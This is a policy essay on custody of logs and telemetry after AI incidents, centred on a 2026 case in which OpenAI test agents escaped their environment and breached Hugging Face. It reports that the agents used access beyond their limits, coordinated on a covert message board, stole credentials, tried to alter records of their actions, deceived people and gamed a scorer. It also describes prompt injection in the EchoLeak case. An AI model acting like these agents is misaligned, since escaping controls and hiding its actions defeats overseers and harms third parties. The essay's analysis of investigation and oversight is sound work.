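# Who Should Control Logs and Telemetry After an AI Incident

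## What an AI incident record contains and who holds it

An AI incident record is all the data from which an investigator can reconstruct an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its limits. Much of it consists of logs, which are time-ordered lists of events that a system writes as it runs, and telemetry, the measurements that a running system sends back to its operator, such as network traffic, resource use and alerts. The record also includes the text the model produced, the model's version and settings, and the messages of the staff on duty. No single party typically holds all of it, but the company that developed the system usually has parts that nobody else has, such as the training data and the history of changes to the model. The company decides who may read those parts, and it can describe the event to the public in its own words.

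Whether the developer should have all of that control is an open policy question. The developer could keep the records under legal duties, or a public investigator could take charge of them, as happens after air accidents. An independent custodian could hold a copy from the start, or courts and the people harmed could obtain what they need through lawsuits. Choosing among these arrangements requires knowing roughly what the record contains, because different companies often hold different parts of it and some parts disappear between one request and the next.

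### What counts as an incident

The usual starting point for defining an AI incident is the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others and finds that they differ on whether near harm counts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near harm, while the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. But it also counts a model deceiving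 its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The wider definition is safer for record-keeping because a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, leaves the same kinds of records as a disaster, and routine deletion removes them on the same schedule. Sidhu and colleagues also ask when a single incident begins and ends, which matters when someone has to decide which dates the preserved logs should cover.

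### The kinds of record

Prompts and outputs show what people asked for and what they received. The prompt is the whole input, or context, which includes the user's words, the standing instructions that a developer or business places before every conversation (the system prompt), any documents the system looked up, and results from other programs. An attacker can plant a command in such a document (prompt injection), so a saved chat without its context may leave out the cause of the incident. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision) should contain. They recommend keeping the full context in tamper-proof storage, because manipulated text may be gone once the run ends.

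Recorded reasoning is the text a model produces before it answers or acts, and it can help explain why the model acted as it did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests. They also warn that such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and that penalising a model for bad reasoning can lead it to hide the bad behaviour. Recorded reasoning is good evidence when it agrees with the model's actions, but weak evidence on its own.

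The system's tool calls show what it did. These are the model's requests to other programs, such as to run a web search, make a payment or execute a command on a server. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the tools an agent could use from those it did use, with the exact arguments and responses. They also ask for the chain of delegation, which shows who gave the task to whom and under whose identity each call ran. Without this chain, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an agent got around its permissions or had been given too many. A run's transcript consists of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and any recorded reasoning.

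Sandbox and network logs are written by software outside the model. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which the model runs. The logs show what the system connected to and whether its commands worked, so they can be used to check the transcript. But a compromised agent may alter them to hide what it did, which is one reason for making logs tamper-evident.

Monitoring alerts help establish what the operator knew and when. The absence of an alert proves little. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

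The model version and settings identify the system that acted. An investigator needs the exact version to rerun the event, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each output. A provider can update a model without telling anyone.

An incident record also includes staff messages and decisions, which help explain why people allowed an event or failed to stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's later technical report, on-call staff had looked into an alert from the same series of tests on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop the run, which no transcript would show.

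*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the traces that AI systems leave and tested the catalogue on the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Of the 30 AI-related items it identified in the public file, 26 were policies, procedures, audits and other governance material, and the other four were inputs to or outputs from the driving system. The paper advises investigators to begin with governance documents, which need no special techniques, and to analyse the model itself only as a last resort, since no reliable method exists for doing so.

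### How soon each record disappears

Digital investigators follow an "order of volatility", collecting the evidence that will vanish soonest first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes such an order for the layers of an AI system.

1. Memory on the AI chips, which holds calculations in progress. New work may overwrite it within a single request, and recovery afterwards is mostly an aspiration.
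2. The assembled context. Unless someone logs it, it usually goes when the request ends.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which only a capture already running will catch.
4. The ordinary memory of the server that runs the model or agent.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The store of documents from which the system retrieves text, which changes as people edit it.
7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory.
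8. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced.
9. The training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

In practice, the retention period, the time before routine deletion, often matters more than this ranking, which describes only the technology. OpenAI's *Your data* sets out the terms for businesses that use its models through its programming interface. By default, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can choose "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of these logs. Cached calculations on the chips last at most 24 hours, and temporary workspaces in which a model runs code disappear when they expire. Staff messages are not among the nine layers, and how long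 they last depends on how a company has set up its email and chat.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a problem they call the volatility reachability inversion. Short-lived evidence survives only if someone turned on logging before the incident. Durable evidence, such as weights and training data, often best explains the cause, but the developer holds it and the party first affected cannot access it.

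### What investigators need, and why

Ezell and colleagues identify the data an investigator needs by considering the possible causes of an incident and what data would test each one. The cause may lie in how the developer built the system, such as poisoned training data or a badly worded system prompt. It may lie in the circumstances, such as a hidden instruction on a web page or a tool with too many privileges. Or the agent may have overlooked, misread or mishandled something during the task. The other factors usually contribute to errors of this last kind.

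Activity logs come first because they bear on all of these causes. They cover every input and output of the model and the software around it. System documentation and change logs show whether a recent update introduced the fault. In some cases, the investigator also needs access to the same model version in the same environment to rerun the event. Information about tools covers what each tool allowed, how the agent got access to it, its state before and after the event, and which errors it returned.

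In the EchoLeak case, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described it. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the notices whether Copilot had failed to recognise the email's hidden command as an attack or had recognised it and complied anyway. The two faults need different fixes. An outsider would need the activity logs, the reasoning and the change log to tell them apart and to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

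Much of this material is sensitive, so the proposal splits it between the incident report and logs that companies retain. The report should include the model version, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools and redacted logs. The developer and the business using the model should keep complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation requires it or if agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. In 2025, nearly all of this was only a recommendation, which companies were mostly free to ignore.

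### One incident, five holders

Suppose an online retailer runs a shopping assistant on a developer's model. The retailer writes the instructions and tools, rents servers from a cloud host, and sends each conversation to the developer's model over the internet. When a shopper asks whether a kettle is in stock, the assistant keeps checking a small manufacturer's stock page until the requests knock the manufacturer's site offline for the weekend. The page might have contained a hidden instruction, the retailer might never have set a limit on repeated calls, or the developer might have changed the model the day before.

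| Record | Developer | Retailer | Cloud host | Shopper | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | For a time | If it logs them | No | Yes | No |
| Full context sent to the model | For a time | If it logs it | No | No | No |
| Raw reasoning | For a time | Only if the developer passes it on | No | No | No |
| Tool calls as carried out | No | If it logs them | Traffic data | No | Incoming requests |
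| Developer's safety alerts | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Weights, training data, change history | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Developer's staff messages | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Retailer's staff messages and settings | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Damage to the site | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A different party holds the evidence for each suspected cause. The hidden instruction would appear in the context, the missing limit in the retailer's settings, and Thursday's change only in the developer's files. If the retailer has chosen zero data retention, the developer keeps no copy of the chat or context after the request ends. If the retailer kept no logs either, the only remaining record may be what is on the shopper's screen.

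The manufacturer is worst placed, because it has a list of requests from a cloud host's addresses but doesn't know whose model was behind them. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe this evidence as split across parties. The victim sees the harm but not the account responsible, while the developer has the account but cannot easily find the right session among many others. They propose that an authorised body plant distinctive text where the agent will read it, then ask the developer to search its logs for that text. Staeves and colleagues point out that a record's location also determines which country's courts and procedures apply, and so whether an investigator can get the record.

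When a developer tests its own model on its own systems, as happened in July 2026, it fills the first three columns by itself, and only the injured party has any independent evidence.

### White-, grey- and black-box access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by what they can access. White-box access covers the model's weights, training data and configuration. Grey-box access covers parts of the deployment such as logs, prompts, document stores and tool calls, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and observable behaviour. (An aircraft's "black box", by contrast, is a recorder that investigators open.) In the kettle case, the developer has white-box access, the retailer has grey-box access and the manufacturer has black-box access. In practice, access is often more uneven than these categories suggest.

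Their process model applies the four phases of an investigation (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting) at each of these levels. They illustrate it with an invented financial firm whose assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The AI model's provider takes a signed copy of the weights and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm freezes its document store, replays what it can, and finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. It reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The regulator can preserve only transcripts and reported version numbers, and learns that the provider has since updated the model. It can show a pattern of harm but not its source, because it lacks "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between the behaviour and the exact system that produced it. The scheme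 has not been tested on a body of real cases, but it shows that a regulator with black-box access depends on the company under investigation to establish the cause.

### Four powers over the record

Arguments about "control" of a record often conflate four powers that different bodies could have. Custody is physical or technical control of the record, including the ability to delete it. Access is the ability to read the record, which a holder can grant without giving up custody. The other two powers are publishing the record itself and commenting on the event in public.

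Encryption can let one party hold records that only another can read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an option in which OpenAI stores customers' content but the customers control the keys, so OpenAI's staff cannot read it. Outsiders can also read records they do not hold, on the holder's terms. After the July breach, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two were able to publish 91 pages of analysis, but not the underlying records. Hugging Face was the victim but had no power over the agents' traces, so its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had to ask OpenAI on social media to release them, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent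 Traces, $100M Compute*.

A company can keep thorough records without publishing all of them. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should log from the smaller part it should disclose in a report, because an attacker could provoke an incident just to force the company to reveal secrets.

### The holder's conflict of interest

A holder has a conflict of interest when it controls what others can learn from the record and stands to gain or lose from what they learn. A developer may have to pay damages in court, face action by regulators, or lose customers' trust. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

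A company can also have a reason to overstate an incident, because a dangerous incident suggests a powerful model, and that impression may help the company sell its models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported that OpenAI's first disclosure of the July breach used the phrase "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The phrase may well be accurate, but it also promotes the models, and readers without the logs can't easily judge whether it overstates what the models did.

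The retailer and the manufacturer also have a stake in what the record shows. The retailer would rather the cause be a faulty model than a limit missing from its own settings, and the manufacturer has a claim to pursue. The developer differs from them because it alone holds much of the record.

An accurate account of an incident can still leave out a crucial message, and an outsider who cannot read the record cannot detect the omission. This justifies safeguards, such as a second holder or an independent reader, even without a finding of bad faith. None of the evidence here shows that any particular holder has lied, and OpenAI itself disclosed the June decision to let the tests continue, which does not reflect well on the company.

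## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, told through its records

For a week in July 2026, Hugging Face had detailed logs of a break-in but did not know whose AI system was behind it. OpenAI, which had the transcripts of the agents that broke in, did not know what they had done. On 20 July, the two companies linked the break-in to those agents by comparing evidence.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It later let in three reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts about 1,200 agents that left one another messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted for its test environments. About 700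 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI already had

OpenAI's evidence went back to 12 May, the date that its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives for the first message on the agents' improvised board. Later that month, an internal team noticed activity on the board and internet access that the agents should not have had. On-call staff had already traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board when they advised on 27 June that the tests could continue. Then the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and on 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

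OpenAI had custody of all the evidence, but different teams had seen different parts of it and nobody had put them together. The company now runs a system that monitors agents' reasoning, and it estimates in hindsight that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that estimate is right, the transcripts contained the warning before the breach, but nobody was reading them.

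### How the two companies made the link

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had logged more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried them out. Hugging Face did not know which model powered the system. It had brought in outside forensic specialists and informed the police.

Hugging Face had also struggled to read its own logs. The commercial AI models it first tried refused to sort through them because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Two weeks later, the same kind of filter blocked the reviewers at OpenAI until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without it. Logs this long are of little use without a model that will process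 them, so an AI company can limit an investigation through its models' restrictions even when it does not hold the logs.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI's transcripts contained days of reasoning about how to get into Hugging Face.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's accounts. OpenAI did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. Its investigators followed the agents' files to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had saved from that account, and contacted Hugging Face again.

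Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the incident. Its investigators had also found the hostname (the name that identifies a machine on a network) of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, and learned from the answer that its own agents had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picked this out as the best detail in OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

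The hostname might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but only OpenAI could confirm which models were responsible and what they had been told to do.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said it was investigating with Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praising the collaboration. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported on outside AI executives who wanted to know more. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review but gave no date.

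### Two accounts of the same break-in

Hugging Face published its forensic timeline about a month before OpenAI's report. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze) dates the timeline to 27 July, while *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives 29 July. The timeline has named authors, gives times to the minute and quotes the agents' commands verbatim. According to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

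Many of those details came from a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, was renting. The agents had taken it over and used it as their base. Hugging Face was lucky to retrieve some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while fighting off the intrusion, and it matched them with its own platform's logs. Without the sandbox logs, it would have seen only what reached its own servers.

OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August. It covers a much longer period, with a table of events that starts on 20 April, and includes things only OpenAI could know, such as its internal alerts and what the agents did on its own network up to 19 July. Forlini found it noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's account. It is almost all prose, with no code, hardly any of the agents' messages and not the prompt OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's shorter post of the same day quotes a few more messages,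 along with lines of reasoning. Security specialists can check Hugging Face's account against the commands it printed, but they have to take most of OpenAI's on trust.

The two companies' records also supported different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

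The evidence for this is good but not perfect. The reviewers had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for around 60% of them, and finding answers or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for roughly 30%. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Still, a company that believed Hugging Face's account might just hide the answers better, which would do little about agents that already had them.

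### What containment destroyed, and what OpenAI kept

Stopping an intruder can destroy evidence. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised. OpenAI reimaged its own compromised machines, replacing everything on their disks with a clean copy, and began rebuilding the whole affected cluster, along with its database and storage. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Any files or running programs that nobody had copied first would have been lost.

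OpenAI had good reason to act quickly. On 19 July the agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster, and leaving the machines as they were for investigators to examine would have been reckless. The rebuild of Artifactory in early July is harder to judge. As a side effect, it cleared the agents' message board before the response leaders understood what the board was, and the agents set up a new one within days.

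OpenAI reports that it kept the storage of the Artifactory system it took offline on 5 July, and that it saved the files from the Organization 1 account before removing them from public view. It also copied the second message board on 20 July, which gave the reviewers their largest source of data. In its account of the response, OpenAI does not mention copying the compromised machines before wiping them. It may well have done so, since incident responders often do, but outsiders cannot tell.

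Even the copy of the message board may not be fully accurate. The agents had tried to alter records of their own actions, and by 19 July they had administrator control of the system that held the board. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that any edits had materially changed the copy, but could not rule it out. They also found that some transcripts stopped early and that the containers in which the agents worked sometimes reset themselves, which erased perhaps 3 to 4% of the relevant activity.

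OpenAI deactivated the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, encrypted its weights and moved them to restricted storage. This makes sense as a safety measure, and it preserves one of the most important pieces of evidence. But the reviewers could not run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The reviewers therefore could not test an explanation by putting the same model back in the same situation.

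### The terms of the outside review

OpenAI agreed the terms on 29 July with the reviewers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

The agreement limited them to seven questions:

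1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute?

A day earlier, METR had published a proposal for what such an investigation should cover. Six of the seven questions closely match that proposal, and OpenAI asked for the one about the test. The agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also ruled out judging OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its plans to fix things. The reviewers could therefore describe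 the agents' actions in detail but not say whether OpenAI should have stopped them.

Sources disagree about the dates. Forlini reported a period of 7 to 13 July, as did a short summary by Greenblatt (2026) that has the same title as the full report. In the full report, the period OpenAI set runs from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI told the reviewers that it chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Virtually all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the first message boards, in May, and the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

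OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public from what the reviewers published, except the general scope and terms of their work. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They paraphrased some of the rest. The reviewers state at the start of their public report that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report points out. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and had no mandate to check it.

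### How the data grew

The reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, and staff decided what to provide. The results varied considerably between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | How complete the data was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then about 1.2 million | Unclear |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 1.2 million | Transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity |
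| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | About 1.2 million | Transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This search missed most of what happened. Wijk and colleagues discovered the gap when they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that wrote them. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three to a transcript in their set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and traced about a quarter.

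On 3 August, the reviewers had sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but offered to continue with the data they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that collecting everything would take much longer. After the test showed how much was missing, OpenAI gathered a larger set using a simple search for any agent that had used the board. When the reviewers ran the test again, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the new set.

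The extra data changed the reviewers' account. Until the third visit, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept coming up in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others. An outside reader of an earlier draft could not have spotted that mistake.

### An OpenAI model reads the transcripts

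The three reviewers had six days and over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). They could not read everything themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Wijk and colleagues reported that this sometimes went badly. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The reviewers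 found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

I would not discount the main findings because of this weakness. The reviewers checked many extracts by hand, and in a sample of 20, their reconstructed times matched OpenAI's data to within minutes. But the weakness matters most for their finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people, because that finding depends on a model detecting and reporting deception.

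### An excellent precedent, or the company's choice

The reviewers thanked OpenAI and called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. They had some reason to, because OpenAI gave them over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, let them question nine researchers at a busy time, and twice invited them back when their data proved inadequate.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, gave OpenAI credit for letting outsiders investigate at all. They objected that OpenAI, which had built the model and had a great deal to lose, chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They accepted that there might be legitimate reasons for the limits, but did not think OpenAI should have set them.

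The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cotra, one of the reviewers, also said that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. The review shows how depending on a company's goodwill can affect even careful people. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced judgement calls as they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but an investigator who did not need the next company's permission would not have had to weigh that risk.

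I think the critics have the stronger argument about future incidents, though the reviewers are right that this review was far better than nothing. OpenAI could have ended the review after the second visit, when the transcripts covered less than a third of the activity. The reviewers would have said so in their report but would have had no way to get the rest.

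## The developer keeps the records under legal duties

No law required OpenAI to give outside reviewers access to the records of its July breach, or to maintain that access. The least disruptive remedy is to leave the records with the company but require it to report serious incidents by a deadline and keep certain files for a set period. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all chosen some version of this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's version as relying on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

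Legislators like this approach partly because companies find it acceptable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026. The strictest state bills had failed, while those closest to what companies already did had become law.

### The industry's case

The fullest statement of the industry's view is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief describes incident response as "primarily led by the affected developer's technical, legal, and security teams". Outside lawyers and forensic consultants may help, as may government agencies in serious cases. The brief doesn't discuss who should hold the logs.

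Part of the case for leaving the records with the developer is that only its staff can cut off a misbehaving model within minutes, because they have the passwords and know how the systems fit together. When agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, waiting for an official to take possession of the servers would have made things worse. The need for speed is a good reason for the developer to run the response, but a weaker reason for it to have the only copy of the logs, since someone else could receive a copy once the emergency is over.

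The developer also understands its own logs. Hugging Face recorded about 17,000 of the intruder's actions but could not tell which model took them. However, OpenAI's on-call staff let the tests continue in June despite their familiarity with the company's logs. An outside investigator would need the developer's engineers to explain the records, but the engineers can do that without controlling the records.

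Secrecy is a more serious concern. An incident record may contain customers' conversations or a working method for exploiting a flaw that nobody has fixed. The July agents used such a flaw to get out of their test environment, so an unedited transcript published that week could have shown an attacker how to exploit it. If the record includes the model's weights, anyone who steals a copy has the model. Every additional holder is another target, and a state emergency office is not obviously better at guarding weights than the company that made them. Partly for these reasons, the state laws let developers redact parts of published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

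The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies stop sharing what they know if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in their models or safeguards, threats from outsiders, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no example or figure, so outsiders can't judge how much the arrangement achieved.

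The Forum also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for analysis, because a company that has to explain the cause within days may get it wrong. OpenAI's experience supports this, since its technical report came five weeks after its first, preliminary disclosure.

But the argument from candour supports keeping the logs confidential, whoever holds them. A regulator could hold a full copy and keep it secret. There is also little evidence yet on whether confidential reporting makes AI companies more forthcoming. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it reviews from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029.

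### Three state laws with the same trigger

All three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in almost identical words. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
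2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

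The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours and requires them to report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. New York's governor signed the final text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

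The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also allows 72 hours for reporting, and reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Capitol News Illinois (2026) covered the signing on 6 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Of the three laws, only California's was in force during the breach.

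The reports can be as short as one paragraph. California's reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces in full, requires developers to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and to say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office has to review only the developers' reports.

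The states' main retention rule requires a developer that publishes a redacted document to keep the removed information for five years. This has little to do with incidents. A company must keep the unredacted copy of its safety policy but can delete the logs of a model that escaped on its usual schedule. Illinois also requires the developer to keep the auditor's report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years.

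Two legal duties could indirectly improve record-keeping. First, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical incidents. If a company promised in its framework to preserve logs, New York's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first failure to do so and up to $3 million for each later one. But the company decides what to promise, and can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Second, developers may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the attorney general would usually need the records to prove that a statement was misleading.

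Illinois's annual audit is the strongest safeguard in the three laws. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must be able to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit. This gives an outsider a legal right of access, which the reviewers from METR and Redwood Research never had. The developer may still require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may forbid notes and copies. But the auditor's job is to check whether the company followed its framework over the year, which is a different task from reconstructing a particular incident.

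### What the EU law adds

The EU AI Act has the rules on logs that the states lack, but mostly for different systems. Its detailed duties cover "high-risk" AI, meaning systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep those logs for at least six months if it controls them. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the business that uses the system. The shopping assistant in the kettle example normally would not count as high-risk. If it did, the developer and the retailer would each have to keep their own part of the record.

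Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authority, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the cause. None of the state laws has an equivalent.

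Models like OpenAI's come under a separate part of the Act, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The usual threshold is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 55 obliges their providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for a first report, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories also agree to analyse the root cause and to keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years. CSIS notes that the EU covers more models than any American state and more kinds of harm, including disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights.

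The two sets of EU duties take effect at different times. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Companies therefore do not yet have to follow the EU's clearest rules on keeping logs and leaving a system unaltered.

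| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident | Serious incident |
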